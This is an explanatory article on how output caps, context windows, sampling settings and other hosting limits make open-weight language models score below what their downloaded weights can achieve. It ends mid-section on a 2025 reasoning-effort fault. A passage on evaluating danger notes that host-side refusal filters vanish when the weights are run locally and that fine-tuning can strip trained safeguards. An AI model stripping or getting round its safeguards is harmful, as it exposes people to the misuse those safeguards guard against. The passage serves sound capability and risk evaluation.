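# How limits on hosted access can understate what open-weight AI models can do

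## Open weights, hosted endpoints and what a test score measures

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Companies also host these models and sell access over the internet, and many published test scores come from the hosted copies. These companies cap the length of a reply, limit how much text fits into a request, and fix or ignore some settings. Someone who downloads the model can lift those limits, so a score from a hosted copy can understate what the model can do. The gap ranges from nothing to so large that the score is useless as a guide to the model's abilities. People use these scores to choose between models and to judge whether a model is dangerous, and a gap that hardly matters when choosing a model can be serious when judging its danger.

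### Weights, tokens and endpoints

A language model works with tokens, short pieces of text that are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the reply ends. The calculation uses numbers called weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every user. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes the weights as encoding what a model learned in training.

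A model's weights are not enough to run it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to compute the next-token probabilities for any input. Open-source models must meet further requirements. Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and without training code, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not class them as open source.

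Anyone may download such a model, but few people have the machines to run a large one. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes. No single AI chip has that much memory, so running the model takes several linked chips. In *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes trying it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host the model. Nine companies offered it there, almost all at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Willison also quotes a measurement of 43,000 output tokens per task on one widely used set of tests. At those prices, the output for one task costs about 19 cents, so an evaluator would pay around $190 for the output from a thousand tasks, without having to buy hardware.

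Each of those nine copies is an endpoint, which is a hosted instance of a model that a customer's program reaches through an API (a fixed format for requests and replies). The host is the company that runs the endpoint, either the developer or a third party. Local deployment means running the downloaded weights on machines the operator controls. A rented cloud server counts as local if the operator decides what runs on it.

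Popular models have many hosts. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 hosts in a sample from late 2025, and 24 of them served at least one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Hosts tended to charge similar prices for the same model but differed more in context length, supported request formats and error handling. Li, He and colleagues conclude that identifying what a customer gets requires knowing the host, its limits and the date as well as the model's name.

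Evaluators also rent access because they want results soon after a release, and setting up a large model themselves takes time. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the developer's own endpoint often comes with weaker data-security guarantees than third-party hosts offer, so an evaluator with secret test questions may avoid it.

### From a question to a score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write a benchmark score as a chain of functions, each working on the output of the one before:

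$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

Here $D_b$ is the dataset of benchmark $b$, $P_b$ turns its questions into prompts, $I_b$ runs model $m$ on them, $E_b$ extracts and scores the answers, and $A_b$ combines the results into one number. A single item from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each, can illustrate these steps.

The evaluator first wraps the question in instructions. Epoch AI looked at four public code libraries and found that each worded these instructions differently. The text then goes into the chat template, a pattern of special markers that separates the user's words from the model's. The developer chose that pattern in training. The host applies it at an endpoint, but local operators have to apply it correctly themselves.

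The prompt must fit into the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. The developer sets this maximum through the model's design and training, but a host may offer less. A GPQA question takes up very little of the window, but a long document or the record of an agent's last hundred steps may not fit.

Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, and some have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much. The developer defines the levels and the evaluator picks one, but the host still has to receive the setting correctly. When Epoch AI tested the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B through OpenRouter, one host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the setting correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token from the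 probabilities, are another difference, since hosts vary in which ones they accept.

All of that reasoning counts against the output cap, the most tokens an endpoint lets a model generate in one reply. The host sets this cap, but the evaluator may request fewer tokens, so either limit can cut a reply short. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, for example, describes speed tests that request as many tokens as the endpoint allows, up to 65,536, or up to 128,000 for endpoints whose reasoning often runs longer.

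GPQA-Diamond usually needs no tools, but in a software repair task the model writes requests to open files or run commands, and a scaffold carries them out. The scaffold is the software that runs a model as an agent by giving it tools, prompts and memory and calling it repeatedly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls it a harness and lists what it controls: what goes into the context, how to read a tool request, when to retry, what to summarise and when to stop. A local operator can choose the scaffold and whether to allow tool requests, but an evaluator using a hosted endpoint chooses only the scaffold, because the host determines whether the endpoint accepts tool requests at all.

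The evaluator alone controls the last steps. A program searches the reply for the chosen option, and a grader compares it with the answer key. The rule for extracting the answer can change the score substantially. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored the same generated answers to school-level maths problems with three plausible extraction rules and got results from 54.59% to 90.37%. The evaluator also decides whether a request that fails with an error counts as a wrong answer or is retried.

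A benchmark's own settings can also make a score artificially low. One cybersecurity benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited stops the model's output at the first line break. The open-weight model Qwen3.6 puts a line break in its reasoning, before any answer, so its replies came back empty. Correcting this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Berriche and colleagues ran their open-weight models on local servers, so a host could not have caused the loss.

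### Understatement, and why resources belong in the definition

The chain of functions can be folded into three inputs. Let $w$ be the weights, and let $T$ be the tasks together with the rules for extracting and grading answers. Let $c$ be the configuration, meaning everything else that affects the result: limits, sampling, numerical precision, prompt format, tools, scaffold and budget. A score is then $S(w, c, T)$. Write $c_e$ for the configuration at the endpoint and $C(R)$ for all the configurations that a local operator with resources $R$ could run. Understatement is the difference

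$$U(R) = \max_{c \in C(R)} S(w, c, T) - S(w, c_e, T)$$

with the same weights and the same tasks on both sides.

Verma tested Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 1,319 maths problems and changed only the output cap. Accuracy was 51.55% at 256 tokens, 93.25% at 1,024 and 93.18% at 4,096. If an endpoint imposed the 256-token cap and a local operator could use any of the three, the endpoint's score would understate the model's accuracy by 41.7 percentage points. If the endpoint allowed 1,024 tokens, the understatement would be zero. The average reply was only about 290 tokens long, and nearly all the room added by the higher caps went unused.

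$R$ stands for machines, time, tokens and skilled labour, and without it the formula has no definite value. The maximum never falls as $R$ grows, and under some grading rules it rises even if the model guesses at random. On a four-option question, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time, so if any correct attempt earns full credit, a "best reachable" score means little without the number of attempts. Larger budgets can produce genuine gains on real tasks, but those scores also need a stated budget.

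When $R$ is small enough, understatement becomes negative. Someone who can only run a heavily compressed GLM-5.2 on a workstation may well do worse than a customer of a good endpoint. Skill matters as well as hardware. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members, warns in its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that degraded serving is a particular risk when evaluators host a model themselves, through compression, software bugs or a wrong chat template. Verma cites a survey in which one model's maths score varied by 16.60 points depending on the inference engine, the program that executes the model. The usual yardstick for judging endpoints is therefore a reference deployment, a local deployment set up to the developer's recommendations, and some endpoints fall measurably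 short of it.

Nobody can try every configuration in $C(R)$, so in practice the first term is the best score anyone has found so far, which may be below the true maximum. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of larger token budgets, treats its results as a conservative lower bound because it used one scaffold and a deliberately simple procedure. Chance can also make the estimate too high. Epoch AI varied prompts and temperature for a GPT-OSS model on GPQA-Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant. With 198 questions, a single run at that level has a standard error of about three points. Anyone who took the 80% as the model's true best and subtracted the 74% would report six points of understatement that may be only noise. The International Network's guide recommends choosing the configuration on one part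 of the tasks and reporting the score on another, with 20–30% held back as a starting point.

Readers often cannot tell which configuration produced a score. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models. Only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

### Three questions that one score may answer

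The best test depends on what the reader of a score wants to know. Some readers want to compare models under equal conditions, while others want to know what an ordinary user will get. Still others, mostly people concerned with misuse, want to know what a capable and well-funded operator could get from a model.

Suppose a host serves two open-weight models, A and B, and caps replies at 8,000 tokens. An evaluator gives each model one attempt at each of 100 hard problems. A solves 50 and B solves 40. This comparison is fair, at least for replies of that length, and the scores are also good estimates of what the host's customers will get, because they work under the same cap. But suppose the cap cut off A's reasoning in 30 of its 50 failures. An operator with the weights and enough memory removes the cap, and A finishes those 30 attempts and gets 20 right, which raises its score to 70. The endpoint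 test understated what A can do when run locally by 20 points, and the evaluator could not have known this from the score of 50 alone.

The numbers are invented, but evaluators do design tests around these different purposes. For agent tasks, Epoch AI recommends using one standard scaffold when comparing models, and using leading products when looking for the limits of what models can do. Artificial Analysis wants to measure what ordinary customers experience, and its terms forbid hosts from giving its test traffic better service than the public gets. The purpose also affects how many attempts a test needs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance, and that a handful of long, closely supervised attempts can show that a model is able to do something.

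Models tested under equal conditions may rank differently under other conditions. Zhang and colleagues cite a coding benchmark on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other under a standard scaffold, while changing the scaffold moved one of those models' scores by 9.5 points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that published scores mix what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do. Such scores are acceptable in a league table if everyone knows the scaffold, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a model cannot do something.

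### Changing the configuration and changing the weights

Lifting an output cap, adding tools or buying more attempts changes $c$ but leaves the released weights $w$ unchanged. The holder of the weights can also train them further, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. This replaces $w$ with new weights $w'$, and $S(w', c, T)$ can exceed the highest score the original weights reach under any configuration. NTIA notes that such customisation typically takes far less computing power and expertise than training a model from scratch.

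Refusals show why the two need separate treatment. A model may score near zero on a test of dangerous knowledge because it declines to answer. If the refusal comes from a filter the host has put around the model, it disappears when someone runs the weights locally, and the lost points are understatement in the sense defined above. If the developer trained the refusal into the weights, it remains in the downloaded model. A better prompt may get past it, which is still a change of configuration. But NTIA also describes people removing safeguards by fine-tuning, and no endpoint test of the original weights can measure the result, so an evaluator who wants to measure it has to fine-tune the model too.

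Quantization, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save memory, fits better under configuration, alongside numerical precision, than under customisation. It needs no new training data and is meant to approximate the same model. However, it does change the stored values, and NTIA lists it among the ways of customising a model.

Unlike a host, who can change an endpoint's limits or withdraw it, a developer cannot take back weights that people have already copied. The relevant $R$ for a released model therefore includes the resources of anyone who holds a copy years later, including cheaper machines and scaffolds written after the test.

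## Output caps and context windows

An output cap affects only replies that would exceed it. A model that needs 5,000 tokens to answer a question does equally well under caps of 8,000 and 100,000 tokens, but it can't solve a question that needs 9,000 under the lower cap. The context window has the same kind of threshold. The effect of either limit on a score depends on how many tokens the tasks need, so the same limit can sharply lower a model's score on one test without affecting its score on another.

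### How a cap turns a solvable question into an error

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training reasoning models, describes what happens when the output cap is too small for a model's working. The cap is often one that was ample for models that answered straight away. When the working reaches the cap, generation stops before the model gives an answer, so the extraction program finds nothing and the grader records a zero. The score is the same whether the model was close to the right result or far from it.

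Verma traces small caps to older tasks whose answers were single letters or short phrases. Large caps run out too, though less often. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of how models label legal documents, 17 replies from Qwen models used all 32,768 tokens allowed and stopped before giving any labels. The study counts these separately from a request to Google's Gemini Pro that returned nothing, since a lost request calls for a retry rather than a higher cap.

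APIs normally report why generation stopped, so an evaluator can count the replies that ended at the limit. Verma calls their share the truncation rate and treats it as the main diagnostic. In the Qwen3-8B test on school-level maths, caps of 8, 16 and 64 tokens cut off every reply. At 256 tokens the truncation rate was 59.2%. Doubling the cap to 512 cut the rate to 3.0% and lifted accuracy to 92.04%, and raising it further added little. Verma advises raising the cap and testing again when a low score comes with a high truncation rate. If almost no replies hit the cap, the low score comes from the model, the prompt or the extraction rule, and a higher cap will not help.

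If the host imposes the limit, the evaluator may have to use a different one. According to *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, the team behind the maths benchmark MathArena considers rerunning a model on another host when frequent truncation suggests such a limit.

Hosts can set very different output limits for the same model weights. Z.ai let GLM-5.2 generate up to 163,840 tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert-written questions, according to the model card on Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* page. Z.ai's own API has a limit of 128,000 tokens, according to its documentation page *GLM-5.2*. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview* lists a maximum of 32,768 for NVIDIA's packaged version and a default of 4,096. At that default, the model can generate only one fortieth of the tokens that Z.ai allowed for its published HLE score. Yet both companies advertise a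 context window of about a million tokens, Z.ai for its API and NVIDIA for its package.

### The arithmetic of truncation

Let $L$ be the number of tokens a model would write on a question if nothing stopped it. If every cut-off reply counts as wrong, accuracy under a cap of $c$ tokens is

$$A(c) = P(\text{correct and } L \le c)$$

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model needs 8,000 tokens for each of 40 easy questions and solves 95% of them, 20,000 for each of 40 medium questions and solves 70%, and 60,000 for each of 20 hard questions and solves 40%. Without an output cap, it gets 38 + 28 + 8 = 74 right. With a cap of 32,000 tokens per question, it can't finish the hard questions and gets 66 right. With a cap of 16,000, it can't finish the medium questions either and gets 38 right.

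A second model, B, is terser. It needs 4,000, 10,000 and 25,000 tokens on the same three groups and solves 90%, 60% and 25% of them, for a total of 65.

| Output cap | A: correct out of 100 | A: replies cut off | A: accuracy on finished replies only | B: correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 | 74% | 65 |
| 32,000 | 66 | 20 | 82.5% | 65 |
| 16,000 | 38 | 60 | 95% | 60 |

Model A leads by nine points without a cap and by one point with a cap of 32,000 tokens, but it trails by 22 points with a cap of 16,000. Neither model has changed. The ranking flips because A uses more tokens, and a cap penalises that use whether or not the extra tokens improved its results.

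Models of similar standing can differ widely in output length. On the same tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average of 43,000 output tokens per task for GLM-5.2, 35,000 for Kimi K2.6 and 24,000 for MiniMax-M3. Of GLM-5.2's 43,000 tokens, 37,000 were reasoning. Because these are averages over tasks, some of which take several calls, they do not show how many single replies a given cap would cut off. They do suggest that a tight cap could reduce GLM-5.2's performance more than MiniMax-M3's.

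In the example, the cap affects the hard questions first because they need the most working, and real tests show the same pattern. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports tests of eight models with a cap of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, fewer than 1% of each model's replies hit the cap. On problems from AIME, a harder maths competition, the rate was between 6.8% and 11.4% for the four reasoning models and between 0.3% and 6.8% for the other four. An evaluator who checked the cap only on MATH-500 would therefore have missed the problem on AIME. This also makes caps a problem when assessing danger, because the hardest tasks in a test are often the ones that matter most.

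Dropping the cut-off replies from the count pushes the score too high. In the invented test, A's accuracy on finished replies rises to 95% at the tightest cap, because only easy questions remain. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which tests how models reason about people's preferences, one model left 185 of 8,640 replies unfinished. The tasks came in groups of six, and a strict measure gave credit only for a group with all six right. Leaving out every group with a missing reply gave 38.7% on this measure. Keeping all the groups and counting every missing reply as correct gave only 36.5%, the highest score the model could have reached by finishing those replies.

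It is better to use missing replies to bound the score, counting them all as wrong for the lower bound and all as right for the upper. On single tasks, the bounds in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* were 83.5% and 85.6%, so truncation could have lowered the model's score by about two points at most. The gap between the bounds always equals the truncation rate. For model A at 16,000 tokens, the bounds would be 38% and 98%, and the only way to narrow them would be to rerun the test with a higher token limit.

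### When the simple model goes wrong

The formula assumes that a cut-off reply is worth nothing. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) drops that assumption and splits accuracy into two parts:

$$A(c) = P(L \le c)\,\alpha_c + P(L > c)\,\alpha_t$$

Here $\alpha_c$ is accuracy on replies that finish and $\alpha_t$ is accuracy on replies that do not. On the school-level maths set GSM8K, with a 512-token cap, finished replies were right 99.0% of the time. Unfinished replies were still right 31.8% of the time, because extraction rules and follow-up passes could often recover an answer from partial working. At 128 tokens there was almost nothing to recover. The same effect appears in Verma's figures for the 256-token cap, where only 40.8% of replies finished but 51.55% were scored as correct, so at least a fifth of the correct answers came from replies that the cap had cut off.

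Partial reasoning can also be worse than none. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on AIME problems with between 10% and 70% of the tokens that worked best in each setting. With 10%, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models solved none of the problems, while xAI's Grok still solved 83%. Google's Gemini solved 17% with its reasoning cut short and 67% with no reasoning. Users with a very tight cap may therefore get better results by switching reasoning off. How much a given cap lowers scores depends heavily on the model.

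More fundamentally, the formula treats $L$ as fixed, but a model may write less if it has less room. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 62.4% on a group of tests with about 8,000 tokens per reply. A hard cap of 2,048 tokens cut off 93.3% of its replies and lowered the average to 31.9%. Two versions of the model trained to reason briefly used about 2,000 tokens per reply and scored 61.0% and 62.3%, so most of the original model's extra length was unnecessary for these problems.

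The trained versions have new weights, so the 30-point gap is not understatement as defined earlier. But replies can also get shorter without a change in weights, for example when the prompt states a word limit, when a scaffold shows the model how many tokens remain, or when the user picks a lower reasoning-effort setting. If the model adapts well, the formula predicts too large a loss. Adaptation also makes the truncation rate less useful. A model that shortens its reasoning to fit a known limit may finish every reply and still get questions wrong that it would have solved with more tokens. A truncation rate of zero therefore doesn't show that the limit had no effect, and the evaluator has to check by comparing reply lengths with those from an unrestricted run.

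The formula also implies that allowing longer output can never lower a score. Verma cautions that longer output is not always better, and a model that keeps writing can abandon a correct answer.

### Long documents

With long inputs, the context window matters as well as the output cap. If the window holds $W$ tokens and the prompt takes up $n$ of them, the most a model can write is

$$\min(c,\; W - n)$$

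OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page lists 131,072 tokens as both the model's context window and its maximum output. The model can reach that maximum output only if the prompt is empty. With 100,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, about 31,000 remain for reasoning and the answer combined. Cloudflare has hosted the model with a 116,000-token window, which would leave 16,000. Shortening the window by about a ninth therefore cuts the remaining space roughly in half, and a reply that needs more is cut off early.

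Input truncation happens when the prompt itself does not fit. Some endpoints reject such a request with an error, which makes the problem obvious. In other cases, software between the user and the model drops part of the text without warning. Suppose a question depends on clauses on pages 12 and 280 of a contract, and the software discards the first fifty pages. The model may report that the first clause does not exist, or rely on a similar one. Either way, the reply ends normally, so it is not counted in the truncation rate, and the grader sees what looks like poor reading. An evaluator can catch this by counting the prompt's tokens with the model's own tokenizer and comparing the count with the number of input tokens the endpoint reports.

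A host's context limit understates a model only when it is lower than the limit the model was designed for. The 131,072-token limit on gpt-oss-120b comes from its developer, OpenAI, and also applies to anyone who runs the model locally to OpenAI's specification. GLM-5.2 is designed for about a million tokens, but several hosts offer only 262,000, so someone with the weights and enough memory can give it documents too long for those hosts to accept.

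### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index on 4 August to measure how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each host preserves. It is the broadest published comparison of this kind. The index runs the same tests on hosted copies and on a local deployment of the same weights, so it comes close to directly measuring how much hosted access understates what a model can do.

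The index combines three tests with equal weight. BFCL-500 has 500 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model must write correct requests to tools. HLE-250 has 250 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. AA-LCR-25 has 25 questions, each about a set of documents totalling around 100,000 tokens. At launch, each endpoint was tested three times on BFCL-500 and ten times on each of the other two. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes the revision of 9 November 2026, which raised AA-LCR-25 to 25 repeats to narrow its margin of error, corrected two answer keys and introduced a newer grading model. Scores from before and after the revision are therefore not strictly comparable.

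Artificial Analysis runs the reference deployment on its own servers and publishes the configuration. If $s_i$ is an endpoint's accuracy on test $i$ and $r_i$ is the reference's, the index is

$$I = \frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{s_1}{r_1} + \frac{s_2}{r_2} + \frac{s_3}{r_3}\right)$$

A score of 100 means the endpoint matches the reference. Every request uses the highest reasoning mode, longest output and largest context window that the endpoint supports, so a low score reflects the host's limits and software rather than poor settings chosen by the evaluator. Artificial Analysis computes a 95% confidence interval from the variation between repeated runs of both the endpoint and the reference. It combines the errors from the three tests by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the interval includes 100, the endpoint counts as matching the reference.

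In the first round, the main problem for GLM-5.2 was output caps, which stopped replies before the reasoning was finished. The most restrictive endpoints scored half the reference's accuracy or less on HLE-250. For gpt-oss-120b, the clearest differences came from how hosts handle tool requests, and some endpoints scored 22% on BFCL-500 against 37% for the reference. Some also produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same nominal setting, and short context windows hurt results on the long-document tasks. The lowest-scoring endpoints for both models wrote about half as many tokens as the reference. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above it.

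Averaging hides some of this. An endpoint that halves HLE-250 accuracy but matches the reference on the other two tests still gets an index of 83. That looks like a moderate loss, but it is severe for anyone interested in hard reasoning. By late September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* had index scores for 11 of the model's 17 endpoints. The precision labels in the table below come from a later edition of that listing, which has the same scores.

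| Host | Index | Advertised context window (tokens) | Precision label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FriendliAI | 100% | 1M | none |
| Fireworks | 100% | 1M | none |
| Nebius | 100% | 432k | FP4 (4-bit) |
| SiliconFlow | 99% | 1.05M | FP8 (8-bit) |
| Novita | 98% | 1.05M | FP8 (8-bit) |
| Parasail | 98% | 1M | NVFP4 (4-bit) |
| CoreWeave | 97% | 262k | none |
| Together AI | 97% | 262k | none |
| Baseten | 93% | 1.05M | none |
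| Scaleway | 75% | 262k | none |
| DeepInfra | 73% | 1.05M | FP4 (4-bit) |

The advertised context window is a poor guide to accuracy. DeepInfra had one of the largest windows and the lowest score, while CoreWeave and Together AI reached 97% with windows a quarter of the size. One reason is that none of the three tests needs a million tokens. A 100,000-token input and a long stretch of reasoning fit into 262,000, so the index does not measure how much a shorter window would hurt performance on a 500,000-token document. The advertised window also doesn't indicate the output cap, which is what lowered scores on HLE-250.

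Four-bit precision alone does not explain the low scores either, since Nebius and Parasail use it and score 100% and 98%. An index of 73% could mean that DeepInfra's endpoint reached only 19% of the reference on HLE-250 and lost nothing elsewhere, or that it lost a moderate amount on all three tests. DeepInfra's *Top 5 GLM-5.2 Max API Providers Compared* (2026) lists a cap of 163,840 output tokens as of November, the same cap Z.ai used for its own HLE runs. If that cap was already in place when Artificial Analysis ran the tests, something else caused the low score. If DeepInfra raised the cap afterwards, the 73% does not describe its current endpoint.

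GLM-5.3, the successor, has done better on hosted endpoints. On Artificial Analysis' GLM-5.3 provider page, 22 of the 25 endpoints with a score are between 95% and 99%. The other three score 67%, 73% and 77%. Neither window size nor price is a reliable guide to the score. Two of the three low-scoring endpoints advertise a million-token window, while one with a 164,000-token window scores 97%. The endpoint at 67% is the most expensive, at $34.52 per task on Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, and the cheapest, at $0.45, scores 96%.

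Hosts of gpt-oss-120b advertise almost identical windows, between 128,000 and 131,000 tokens, but their scores on Artificial Analysis' provider page for the model range from 78% at Google Vertex to 104% at Amazon Bedrock. In an earlier edition of that page, which used the first version of the index, Cloudflare scored 70%. Its 116,000-token window was the shortest and would have left less room for the long-document test, but Google's endpoint scored 72% at the same time with a full-sized window. By contrast, all 11 hosts of Kimi K3 score between 95% and 101% on that model's page, including Databricks, which offers 205,000 tokens where the others offer a million. An evaluator would therefore have lost little accuracy on these tests by renting Kimi K3 from almost any host.

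Artificial Analysis chose harder questions for the index because they separate endpoints well, so the losses are probably larger than a customer with everyday requests would notice. But even a score of 100% can understate what the weights can do, because the references run with limited context windows. The reference for GLM-5.3 has a window of 262,144 tokens, although most hosts offer a million. The reference for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 458,752, while Artificial Analysis' *DeepInfra* page lists a million for the hosted version. The reference windows are ample for the three tests, but on tasks that need more, a local operator with enough memory could beat the reference, and the index would not show the difference.

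### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, people began to argue publicly about whether a low score reflects a model's reasoning or a limit on how much it could write. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, including the open-weight pair DeepSeek R1 and V3. The tests were puzzles of adjustable size, which involved moving a stack of disks between pegs (the Tower of Hanoi), swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying a group across a river. On small puzzles, the direct models did as well as the reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero, which the researchers took as a sign of a fundamental limit.

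*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared in reply within the month. Its human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper argues that some of the puzzles had no solution, that a long solution is not necessarily a difficult one, and that automatic grading had wrongly treated limits on output as limits on reasoning. It recommends accepting answers in other forms, so that a test can distinguish knowing a method from typing out every step.

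The objection is strong for the Tower of Hanoi. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. If each move takes ten tokens to write, the answer alone needs about 10,000 tokens for ten disks and about 330,000 for fifteen, twice what Z.ai allowed GLM-5.2 on its hardest exam a year later. No model could solve the fifteen-disk puzzle by listing the moves in a single reply within that limit, however well it understood the puzzle, but a program of a few lines can print the solution for any number of disks.

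The argument is much weaker for the checkers. Swapping two rows of $n$ checkers takes $n(n+2)$ moves, so ten on each side need only 120, or about 1,200 tokens at the same rate. An answer that short fits within the cap, though a model that fails may have used up its allowance on reasoning first. Shojaee and colleagues also reported that the models' reasoning became shorter as they approached the collapse, even though they had tokens left. If truncation alone caused the failures, the reasoning would be longest just before them. The *Comment* argues that models have some awareness of their own limits, which could explain the shorter reasoning, since a model that expects its answer not to fit may stop trying early. A model that gives up for lack of ability would show the same pattern, and a test that accepts a compact answer is one way to distinguish the two causes.

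In a later experiment with a similar design, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) had GPT-5, a closed model, add binary numbers of increasing length under a fixed token allowance, and counted unfinished replies as wrong. Between 3% and 25% of replies ran out of room, depending on how the numbers were formatted. Most of these were at intermediate lengths, so in three of the four formats accuracy did not fall steadily as the numbers grew. Excluding the unfinished replies would have raised accuracy at some of those lengths by as much as 58 percentage points, but it would not have changed the overall grade that the study gave GPT-5 on any task. Binary addition has short answers, however. On a fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, which requires a much longer answer, the overall grade would depend on the cap.

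## Sampling settings, reasoning effort, numerical precision and prompt format

An endpoint with a generous output cap and a full context window can still make a model look weaker than it is. The host's software also picks each token from the model's probabilities, passes on the requested reasoning effort, stores the weights at some level of precision and adds text around the user's prompt. Customers see little of this and often can't change it. People who run the model locally can inspect and change all of it, but they have to configure it correctly without a host's help.

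### Sampling

For every token that could come next, the model calculates a raw score $z_i$. Software converts these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The user or the host chooses the temperature, $T$. Lowering it shifts probability towards the highest-scoring tokens. Suppose there are only three tokens, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Tokens left at top-p 0.9 |
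|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | A, B |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | A, B |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | A, B, C |

Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities to total 100%. At temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, A and B have a combined probability of 91%, so C is removed and their probabilities rise to 73% and 27%. Real vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens, and a long reply takes tens of thousands of draws. If each draw had a 0.1% chance of producing a nonsensical token, a 20,000-token reply would contain about 20 of them. A top-p slightly below 1 prevents most of these.

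At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. Evaluators like it because it seems to make results repeatable, but it can trap a reasoning model in a loop. Suppose a model is repeating a sentence, and each time it finishes there is a 90% chance that it starts the sentence again. With sampling at temperature 1, it leaves the loop after ten repeats on average. With greedy decoding, it never leaves, because another repeat is always the most likely continuation, and the reply continues until it reaches the output cap. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, name DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B as a model in which greedy decoding can cause this. Testing such a model through an endpoint that fixed the temperature at zero would understate what it can do, whereas someone running it locally could raise the temperature.

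Temperature seems to matter little within the normal range. Epoch AI found a six-point spread for gpt-oss across prompts and temperatures, which was about as wide as the spread between repeated runs of a single setup. For its published results, Epoch AI uses each API's default temperature.

The repetition penalty, a less familiar setting, had a much larger effect. It lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, which can hurt a model that needs to repeat numbers while it works through a problem. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, applies a penalty of 1.1 by default. When Pape and colleagues turned it off, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on school-level maths rose by 11.67 points, while Llama 3.1 8B gained only 1.67. The penalty accounts for much of the 16.6-point spread between inference engines that Verma cites. People who run models locally are at risk from this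 default but can fix the problem by changing one number, whereas a customer whose host used the same default might never find out.

Many endpoints also lack features that evaluators use to check results. A seed fixes the random draws so that evaluators can repeat a run, but Epoch AI notes that not every host offers seeds. Token probabilities show how close the model came to a different answer, and an option for many samples per call lets evaluators avoid sending the same prompt repeatedly. The lack of these features rarely lowers a score directly, but it makes faults harder to find and repeated sampling more expensive.

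Even a fixed seed or greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the same reply twice. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number of requests a server processes together, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all change the output. A tiny rounding difference changes one early token, and the reasoning then takes a different course. Verma changed only the code that computes attention, one part of the model's calculation, and got different text on 39% to 55% of prompts. A routing service adds further variation because it may send successive requests to different hosts. Higton, Tucker and Barrie conclude in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* that open weights and a temperature of zero are not enough to make results reproducible through such a service.

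### The reasoning-effort fault of 2025

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to reason at low, medium or high effort, and a line in the system prompt sets the level. When the model is used through a hosted endpoint, the host's software has to write that line. In August 2025, shortly after the model's release, some hosts' software omitted it.

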